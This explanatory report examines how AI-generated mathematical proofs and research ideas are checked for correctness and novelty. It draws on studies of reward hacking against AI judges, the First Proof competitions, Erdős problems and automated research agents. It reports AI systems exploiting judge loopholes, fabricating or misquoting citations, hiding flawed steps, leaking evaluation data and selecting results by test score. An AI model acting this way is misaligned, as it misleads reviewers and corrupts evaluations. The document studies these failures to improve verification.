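Acceptance rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never improved by more than four percentage points. As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead. The larger model gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain. The judges therefore don't explain the smaller model's failure to improve, though they probably do explain its fall to 9%.

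The wrong answers that passed were typically fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

A stronger judge reduced false acceptances but did not prevent them. While the smaller model trained, the false acceptance rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose from 16% to 47%, and that of the 1.5-billion judge rose from 45% to 99%. A 7-billion judge from another family, OLMo, ended at 89%, so size alone was a poor guide. A large lead over the model did not protect a judge either. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge was of the 1.5-billion model, but it started accepting wrong answers sooner and accepted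 more of them. Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to settle whether a judge's own quality or its lead matters more.

Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using rewards from a judge that had the correct answer, and the model's real performance still collapsed.

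### Predicting the first loophole

Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of these patterns a model would exploit first. A pattern can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's "exposure". For example, if 2% of a model's answers show one pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers rewards it about three times. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of answers, earns about one reward per step and should spread later, if at all.

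Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, many from competitions, using seven judges to grade its answers. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first exploit pattern to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern that the judge accepted most readily would have predicted the first one correctly in only six of those runs. All 12 runs used hard problems. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only accepted answer among the eight attempts that the algorithm compares, so training reinforces it strongly.

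The model rarely produced these patterns by itself (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so the researchers planted them in its earlier training. Runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation. The method also predicts only the first exploit, and only from a list someone has written. A fluent solution with a wrong sum would not be on the list. Wang tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how badly a judge would be fooled, but a blind test of the predictors was inconclusive.

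All three experiments trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on school or competition problems. They show that rewards from a judge can rise while accuracy stays flat or falls, but they don't measure how often a leading model gets a wrong research proof past a leading judge. Today's best judges would easily catch a total of 31, but a research proof is much longer than a word problem and usually has no reference answer. The likely danger there is a fluent argument with one bad step, which is harder to spot than a stray bracket.

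### Making judges harder to fool

One fix is to retrain the judge on outputs it wrongly accepted. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found that false acceptances took over in five of ten training runs on competition problems and three of ten on GSM8K. With a retrained judge, this happened in none of the ten runs on either set. Hacking persisted, however, when the model being trained had 7 billion parameters.

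Ackermann and colleagues leave the judge alone and change the training. They argue that hacks often lie on sharp peaks of the score, where a trivial change such as different formatting makes a large difference. Let φ be the model's parameters and J(φ) its average score from the judge. Their method maximises

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The second term, weighted by γ, penalises steepness, meaning how quickly the score changes when the parameters change slightly. Training therefore favours regions where small changes barely affect the score. The penalty prevented the collapse in their GSM8K experiment. Their theory doesn't show that the penalty would help when the judge reliably accepts a whole class of wrong answers, because the score would then be high and flat.

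DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, combines a judge trained to find errors in proofs with a prover trained to report errors in its own. Training begins with proofs that experts have scored. The judge lists the flaws it identifies and gives a score of 0, ½ or 1, and its reward is higher the closer this score is to the expert's. Because the judge could match the expert's score while inventing flaws, a second judge checks whether the flaws are real, and the result also affects the first judge's reward.

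The prover then writes a proof and an assessment of it. About three quarters of its reward depends on the judge's score for the proof and about a quarter on the accuracy of the assessment. If the proof is worthless, a prover that calls it perfect gets no reward, while one that correctly describes the flaw gets about 0.24 out of 1. The prover gets the most reward by finding and repairing the flaw. However, accuracy here means agreement with the judges, so a proof with a flaw they overlook can still get full reward.

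Another safeguard is to keep the judge that guides the work out of the final grading. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses one AI verifier's feedback to guide the search but not to grade the results. Before grading, a separate step compares the statements that a proof cites with their original sources. Experts then audit selected results.

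### First Proof

The best evidence on how experts judge AI-written research proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. According to The Sociable, when the organisers tested GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten questions, two of which were correct.

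Anyone then had a week to try the problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes an estimate that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten, while producing thousands of pages of garbage. Nobody formally graded the answers. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some answers were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems, also notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

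For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten new problems, each of which had a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

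Thirty specialists then refereed 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees per submission. A technical fault had prevented one harness from answering one problem. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations alone. The editors' verdicts were as follows.

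| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In total, 17 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that seven out of ten is the combined result across systems. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems. The Momus team reports that timeouts corrupted parts of its run.

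ProofCouncil's proof for a problem about a heat equation with random noise differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

Referees did not always agree. In problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a result that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. The referees think the result is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the submission, and the editors rejected it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which turned the referee reports into a test for AI judges, dropped one system because its proofs had so many errors, then kept only the proofs on which referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30. Much of the disagreement was probably between neighbouring grades, such as flawless and minor revisions. Only three of the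 16 proofs are correct, which is too few to show much about how often a judge rejects good proofs.

In October 2026 a third round tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered rather than submit a wrong proof. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a blank earned zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a worthless one −1, answering raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. ChatGPT's prompt in the second round had encouraged the opposite by telling the model not to return until it had a complete proof.

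ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, none. Siege left five problems blank, but two of the five proofs it submitted fell short. Leaving problems blank therefore did not make its other answers especially reliable, though five answers are too few to conclude more.

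First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil ran mainly on versions of GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models. With its extra calls, ProofCouncil did better than the plain Astra entry, but it cost $1,888 compared with $36. Citations remained weak. Referees found them adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of Astra's. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling results from the second and third rounds because the problems and the scoring changed.

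### How persuasive wrong proofs fail

In the second round, referees repeatedly noticed that AI systems worked through routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest one only briefly. A reader who checks a few pages at random will mostly see correct work.

The hardest step of a proof may rest on a false lemma. Problem 3 concerns several independent events that each happen with probability p. Each event has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, with probability at least p, the events that happen have a total weight of at least p. The UCLA harness based its answer on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. The referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma, and the sources don't appear to contain it.

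Misquoted theorems are harder to notice because the citation often looks legitimate. In the heat-equation problem, ChatGPT cited a result that holds for almost every starting point and used it as if it held for every one. That difference was the problem's main difficulty, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. In problem 4, ChatGPT cited a real paper for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. Referees flagged wrong or unsupported citations in at least a dozen of the 39 submissions.

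Other submissions do not prove the difficult part. Momus split problem 6 into cases, solved an easy one, and then used an unjustified claim to declare the problem solved. For problem 8, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. *Scientific American* adds that models may bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that the models "are not very honest", whereas students make mistakes without trying to.

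### How to read a suspicious proof

A good first step is to find the key lemma, the claim that makes the rest of the proof easy. It is often where the text suddenly gets shorter or a claim is called standard. The next step is to ask what else the lemma would imply. In problem 3, ChatGPT relied on a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker version would have proved a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. A lemma that would settle an open problem needs a full proof, and ChatGPT didn't give one.

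Small cases can expose a false claim before the reader has followed the argument. Suppose a proof claimed that the inequality in problem 3 holds for every p up to 1/2. Take three events with weight 1/3 each and let p = 0.4. The total weight reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the events happen, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

This is less than 0.4, so the claim is false. Changing the scale is another quick test. Momus based its answer to problem 4 on two inequalities between quantities that depend on the sizes of two boxes. If both boxes are scaled up by a factor of c, one side of each inequality is multiplied by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. No such inequality between positive quantities can hold at every scale, and a referee rejected both for this reason.

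Next, the reader should open every source that the proof depends on and find the exact statement, since a real paper on the right subject may still not support the proof. The theorem's conditions must hold in the new setting, and the proof must not have changed "almost every" to "every". In problem 2, for example, Momus applied a theorem about paper Möbius bands to maps that stretch and shrink the surface, which the theorem doesn't allow. An AI judge can help locate the statements, but the reader should personally compare the source's wording with the proof's for any citation used to resolve the main difficulty.

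If the key lemma is still in doubt, it may be worth formalising that step alone. This takes much less work than formalising the whole paper, at least when the library has the necessary definitions. The lemma in problem 3 is a good candidate because it involves only finite sums and probabilities, while the heat-equation argument would probably need a lot of new groundwork. Once a person has checked the formal statement, an AI prover can try to prove both the lemma and its negation. A proof of the negation shows that the argument fails as written, while a proof of the lemma removes the doubt about that step, provided that the rest of the argument uses the lemma exactly as formalised.

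## Checking whether a correct result is new

A valid proof of the right statement is not a discovery if somebody has already published the result. A referee who confirms every line may not know that an obscure paper from 1981 contains the same argument. Novelty therefore needs a separate check, and for AI-generated mathematics this has often been the hardest part.

### Degrees of novelty

A correct answer from an AI system can be anything from a copy to a new idea.

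| What the system did | Example | Is the result new? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a published solution and cited it | Erdős problem 339, on sums of whole numbers | No |
| Reproduced a solution from its training data without naming the source | Probably GPT-5's proof about clique-avoiding codes | No |
| Worked out a solution that somebody had already found | Erdős problem 935, on products of consecutive numbers | No |
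| Combined known methods in a way that nobody had published | Erdős problem 728, on factorials | Yes |
| Used an idea that specialists had not applied to such problems | Erdős problem 1196, on primitive sets | Yes |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model reproduced a known proof from memory or rediscovered it, because the proof looks the same either way. There is also no sharp line between a new combination of known ideas and a new idea. Barreto, who helped produce the solution to problem 728, stresses in the paper by Feng and colleagues that the solution's argument closely follows earlier human work.

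### The ten "unsolved" problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 on Bloom's website was too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*, he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

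Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions, according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Weil later deleted the post.

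Weil had read too much into the word "open". Feng and colleagues quote a definition by which it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

The searches were still valuable because the solutions were hard to find, as Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The paper that solves problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

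For problem 750, GPT-5 also added a small step of its own. The question was whether certain infinite graphs exist in which every group of m points includes nearly m/2 points with no lines between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper on graphs in which nearly all of any m points split into two sets, with no lines inside either set. It then inferred that the larger set has nearly m/2 points, which partly answers the problem.

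Two months later, Barreto and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another user soon pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. Barreto acknowledged the error and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

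### A proof without its source

GPT-5 named its sources when asked to search for them, but not always when asked for a proof. Bubeck and colleagues include an account from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who gave the model an unpublished question that had interested them for years. The question concerns a network of n points in which a line joins every pair. A clique is any two or more of these points together with all the lines between them. The question asks for the smallest number of sets of lines needed so that every clique shares an odd number of lines with at least one set.

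GPT-5 first gave roughly n as the answer and defended it with several faulty arguments and a citation to a forum discussion that did not exist. When the researchers objected, it produced a short, elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 sets (rounded down) are necessary. The researchers then found a construction that uses exactly that many, so they seemed to have a complete answer to a new question.

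Bubeck and colleagues soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's, nearly three years earlier. When asked in a fresh conversation only whether it knew anything about the question, GPT-5 Pro gave the answer and cited Alon's paper. They conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced the proof without identifying its source.

### Aletheia's 13 answers

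Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted 700 open Erdős problems and correctly answered the intended question in 13 cases. Feng and colleagues sort these answers as follows.

| Verdict on novelty | Erdős problems | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently the first solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Apparently the first solution to one part | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Rediscovery of an existing solution | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
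| Citation of an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Nine of the 13 were therefore already known, and four appear new. The researchers had once counted nine as new. That number had dropped to five when they published the paper, and it fell to four in February 2026, after Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's site, recognised the argument for problem 935. Each reduction came from somebody finding relevant earlier work, not from a mathematical error.

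Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four remaining answers would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, is the most substantial, and mathematicians working with Aletheia later extended its solution into a research paper.

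Human mathematicians rarely duplicate published results this often. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. They think people may also have found the four apparently new ones without bothering to publish them. Selection probably adds to the effect. A system that tries 700 problems will mostly solve the easiest, and those are the ones someone is most likely to have solved in passing.

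In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao points out that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

### Erdős problem 397

Problem 397 is an example of how an answer can pass every other test and still not be new. It concerns the numbers C(k), the number of ways to choose k objects from 2k, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem is to determine whether there are only finitely many ways to pick two groups of these numbers that have the same product but no number in common.

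Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

With k = 3, this becomes C(3)·C(4)·C(50) = C(2)·C(6)·C(49). The proof needs only one formula, which compares neighbouring terms:

C(x) / C(x − 1) = 2(2x − 1) / x

Dividing the left side of Aletheia's equation by the right should give 1. By the formula, the four smaller terms contribute

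C(k)·C(2k − 2) / (C(k − 1)·C(2k)) = (2k − 1)² / ((4k − 1)(4k − 3))

and the two large ones contribute

C(8k² − 8k + 2) / C(8k² − 8k + 1) = (4k − 1)(4k − 3) / (2k − 1)²

The two fractions cancel. When k is 3, they are 25/99 and 99/25.

Anyone comfortable with school algebra can verify this, and it answers the question on Bloom's site. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle later produced the same solution. It then turned out that essentially the same question had appeared as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

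Aletheia's answer is not new. Feng and colleagues count it as a rediscovery because the model's reasoning log shows no sign that it looked up the solution. But the contest problem had been public for more than a decade, so the model may well have encountered it in training. Two AI systems gave the same answer, but that doesn't show whether they recalled it or worked it out, because both could have learned it from the same source or the solution could simply be the natural one.

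### "Subconscious plagiarism" and its limits as a diagnosis

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces knowledge from its training data without acknowledging the source. They suspect this most strongly in problem 1089, on how many points in a high-dimensional space are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. A remark in a 1981 paper answers the question, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log contains no mention of that paper but repeated mentions of its sequel, which has a very similar title and authors.

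The diagnosis is hard to confirm or refute. A large language model may have seen almost any result published before its training ended, so the suspicion applies to nearly every old result it rediscovers. A proof identical to the published one strengthens the suspicion but does not confirm it. For example, Aletheia's construction for problem 935 is the same as one that van Doorn posted on another problem's page on 20 November 2025. Aletheia did not copy it from him, because he posted it after the model's training cutoff and, according to the log, Aletheia never opened the page. However, the ingredients are standard, and Aletheia could have learned them elsewhere.

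The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5's proof about cliques. Alon's paper was probably in its training data, and GPT-5 Pro could name it, so copying is the more likely explanation. But the proof is short and relies on a classical theorem, so a capable system might also have found it independently.

Whether a model rediscovered a known theorem or recalled it doesn't affect whether the result is new, because the earlier author has priority either way. The difference does matter when judging the model, because one that can rediscover a forgotten theorem may be able to prove a new one, while recall shows only that it memorized the theorem.

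### The primitive-sets problem

In April 2026 an AI solved an Erdős problem that specialists had seriously attempted. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each number n in such a set the score 1/(n log n), using the natural logarithm, and added the scores. In 2022 Jared Lichtman proved that the prime numbers have the highest total, about 1.64. The problem, number 1196, concerns sets that contain only large numbers. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible total falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Lichtman could show only that it falls to about 1.399 or less.

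Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing its history. A single prompt was enough, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, and the model found a solution in about 80 minutes. Price sent it to Barreto, who recognised its importance and alerted experts.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method using paths in which each number divides the one before, such as 12, 6, 3, 1. Of any two numbers on a path, one divides the other, so a primitive set contains at most one number from each path. Suppose every path has a weight, and the paths through each number a in the set have a total weight of at least a's score, 1/(a log a). Since no path is counted twice, the set's total score can't exceed the combined weight of all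 the paths. Proving the conjecture requires paths that meet this condition and have a combined weight close to 1.

Earlier work had implicitly used paths that always divide by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. These paths favour numbers without large prime factors, and the simplest version of the argument gives a limit of about 1.78. The new proof instead divides by a random factor, moving from n to n/q with probability

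Λ(q) / log n

Here Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ for all the divisors of n add up to log n. From 12, the path goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Random paths like these remove the excess, so the limit becomes 1 plus an error that shrinks as the numbers grow.

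The formula behind the probabilities was well known in related areas, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". According to Nature, people had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, while GPT-5.4 Pro worked with the original wording and still arrived at an implicit link to probability.

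People contributed much of the explanation. Lichtman called the idea a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs, but he described the raw output as quite poor. Tao writes in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the key step, though not quite in the form the paper gives it. The researchers then used the method to settle several other conjectures, including problem 1217 and a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. They also used it to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. AI involvement in these results ranged from none to complete.

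### Does recombination count as novelty?

A sceptic could argue that even this proof only recombines known mathematics. The von Mangoldt function is a standard tool, mathematicians have long studied random paths, and it is elementary that a primitive set meets each path at most once. On this view, a model trained on existing mathematics rearranges it, and even a surprising rearrangement is not an original idea.

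The usual reply is that much human mathematics also recombines known ideas. Alon's proof about cliques applies a classical theorem to a new question, and nobody would deny that it was new when he posted it. If using known ideas ruled out novelty, most research papers would contain nothing new. The researchers who worked on primitive sets knew the relevant tools, but none of them had found this combination.

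The reply is convincing about whether a result is new, but it doesn't show that all combinations deserve equal credit. The solution to problem 652 applies a published theorem almost directly, and an expert who looked at the problem could probably have done the same. Experts did look at problem 1196, but they took the wrong approach. Another useful measure is how many other problems a method solves, and the method used to prove 1196, the primitive-sets problem, solves many more.

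Some mathematicians set a higher standard. François Charton of the company Axiom told Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that "theory building is completely out of reach right now". By this he meant inventing new concepts and frameworks, rather than finding surprising uses for old ones. In the same article, the number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI with "original ingenious ideas" after OpenAI's unit distance result. These statements are compatible because a proof can contain an ingenious idea without creating a new theory. Charton's remark predates the Riemann proof by six months and may be out of date.

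### How to check that a result is new

The literature search should cover several versions of the problem. A search for the integral in problem 515 would probably have found nothing, but a search for the more general concept in the published theorem might have succeeded. Searching for the answer itself, the key lemma and slightly different statements that would imply the result in one more step can also help. Problem 397 shows that the search should include competition problems and online forums as well as research papers. Searching for the problem's number on Bloom's site won't help find older work, because the numbering dates only from early 2024.

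Language models are well suited to searching for earlier solutions because they can match ideas that appear under different names. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. They saw no fabricated solutions, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. The search should take place in a new conversation, not the one that produced the proof, and a person should open every reference. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a paper that the researchers could not find.

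If several models search for an earlier solution and find none, that is useful but limited evidence that a result is new. Bloom, Tao and others have begun posting such failed searches on the website, and Bubeck and colleagues call them a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. But some sources are very hard to find. When Martin Hairer contributed a problem to First Proof, he overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine had archived. Careful researchers would therefore announce that nobody has found an earlier solution, and list who searched and where.

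Specialists can recognise results that no search would find, including arguments that everyone in a field knows but nobody has written down. The person making the claim should ask them whether they have seen the result or the method before, as well as whether the proof is right. Even a thorough private review can miss something, as van Doorn's late discovery about problem 935 shows.

If an earlier solution turns up, its publication date helps show whether the model could have copied it. A solution published after the training cutoff can't have been in the training data, but one published before it may have been. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI used this principle to test GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by moving downhill in steps. The paper's first version proved a result for steps up to 1/L, where L describes how sharply the function can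 bend, and its second version extended this to 1.75/L. Given only the first version, GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/L. Its proof was quite different from the second version's, which is further evidence that it had not copied.

It also helps to check the system's reasoning log for signs that it looked up the result. Bubeck checked GPT-5 Pro's log and found no web search. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that even when the log shows no lookup, the system may have recalled the result from training.

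It is easier to tell whether an idea matters once other people start using it. Within weeks of the primitive-sets proof, other researchers had used its technique on Erdős problem 858, and Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky had proved similar results for polynomials and permutations. Some of that interest may come from the publicity, and a few weeks is a short time in mathematics. Tao called the proof "a nice achievement" in April 2026 but thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

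## Judging theoretical ideas that have no proof

A hypothesis, a physical theory or a plan for a machine-learning experiment can be valuable before anyone has proved or tested it. Until someone does, people must judge it by checks weaker than a proof assistant's kernel, and an unsound idea can pass any of them.

| Check | How an unsound idea can pass |
|---|---|
| Novelty rating | It copies work that the rater doesn't know, or it is unlike earlier work because it makes no sense |
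| Expert review of a proposal | Its benefits sound plausible and nobody has tried it |
| AI judge | The text describes impressive results, which may be invented |
| Benchmark gain | Someone tried many methods and reported the one that happened to score best |

*LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, rates novelty automatically. It retrieves related papers and bases 70% of the rating on how little the idea resembles them. The other 30% is a language model's estimate. A senseless idea could do well on the larger part because it resembles nothing in the literature. LigBench rates soundness separately, so a high novelty score should always be read together with the soundness score.

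### Ratings before and after the work is done

The most direct way to test such ratings is to carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 43 ideas from that study, all about language models and related software. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24.

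Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without knowing its source. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the core method. They spent about 100 hours each on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
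|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but the differences are not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, not that the human ideas were better. Careless execution is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

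*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the drop partly to the fact that reviewers of a bare idea often have to speculate, while reviewers of a finished project can look at its results. Selection may also have contributed, because the agent generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament in which a language model picked the better of two proposals. The winners were the proposals that looked best on paper. Early ratings were generally poor predictors, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to become less exciting projects.

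Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) used newer models and replaced the human raters with automated experiments. Models proposed changes to a training program and wrote the code, and the measured results determined which ideas to develop further. On a task of training a small model to solve mathematics problems, this search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

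Measured results can be hacked too. During development, models several times changed the program in a way that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers locked the evaluation settings and made the program predict one piece of text at a time. The researchers also report the same accuracy score that the search used to choose its winner, so luck could easily explain the winner's 0.6-point lead over the best student. Luck could hardly explain its 21-point gain over the starting program.

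### Copied proposals

A reviewer who expects original work may not notice copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-generated research documents. These included 36 new proposals from the agent that Si's group had used, four examples that the group had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to paper. An expert who found substantial copying had to name the sources, and Gupta and Pruthi then asked those sources' authors to confirm it.

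The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. In seven, the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. In the other five, a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. The total rises to 36% if cases where the source authors could not be reached are included. The confirmed cases included five of the 14 examples that developers had chosen to showcase.

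The agent's own plagiarism check had missed the copied proposals. It searches for similar papers and uses a language model to compare them with the proposal, but rejects only about 1% of proposals. Other automated tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, were also inadequate for detecting proposals deliberately copied from known papers using GPT-4o.

The experts didn't examine human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do. Source authors may also be quick to recognise their own work. Later research hasn't settled whether newer systems copy less. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts gave high novelty ratings to plans from some newer multi-step systems. The paper suggests that such systems plagiarise less, but it reports no plagiarism check.

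AI judges don't solve the problem of evaluating ideas that have no proof. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared AI models' novelty scores with experts' scores on 1,381 ideas. The models gave reasons similar to the experts', but the models' scores differed considerably from the experts' and clustered in the middle of the scale. A sensible explanation from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that its score is right.

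### Hidden selection in automated research

A benchmark gain depends on how researchers chose which result to report, even though it seems more objective than a rating. Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between methods, and use the third (the test data) once at the end. If they choose the method by its test score, that score no longer shows how well the method works on new data.

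In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make the mistake of using test scores to choose among experiments. They gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept its original choice.

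| System | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation results, before → after the reversal | Chose the one with the worst, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

Both systems were therefore selecting partly by test score, and a reader of the final paper would see only the winner.

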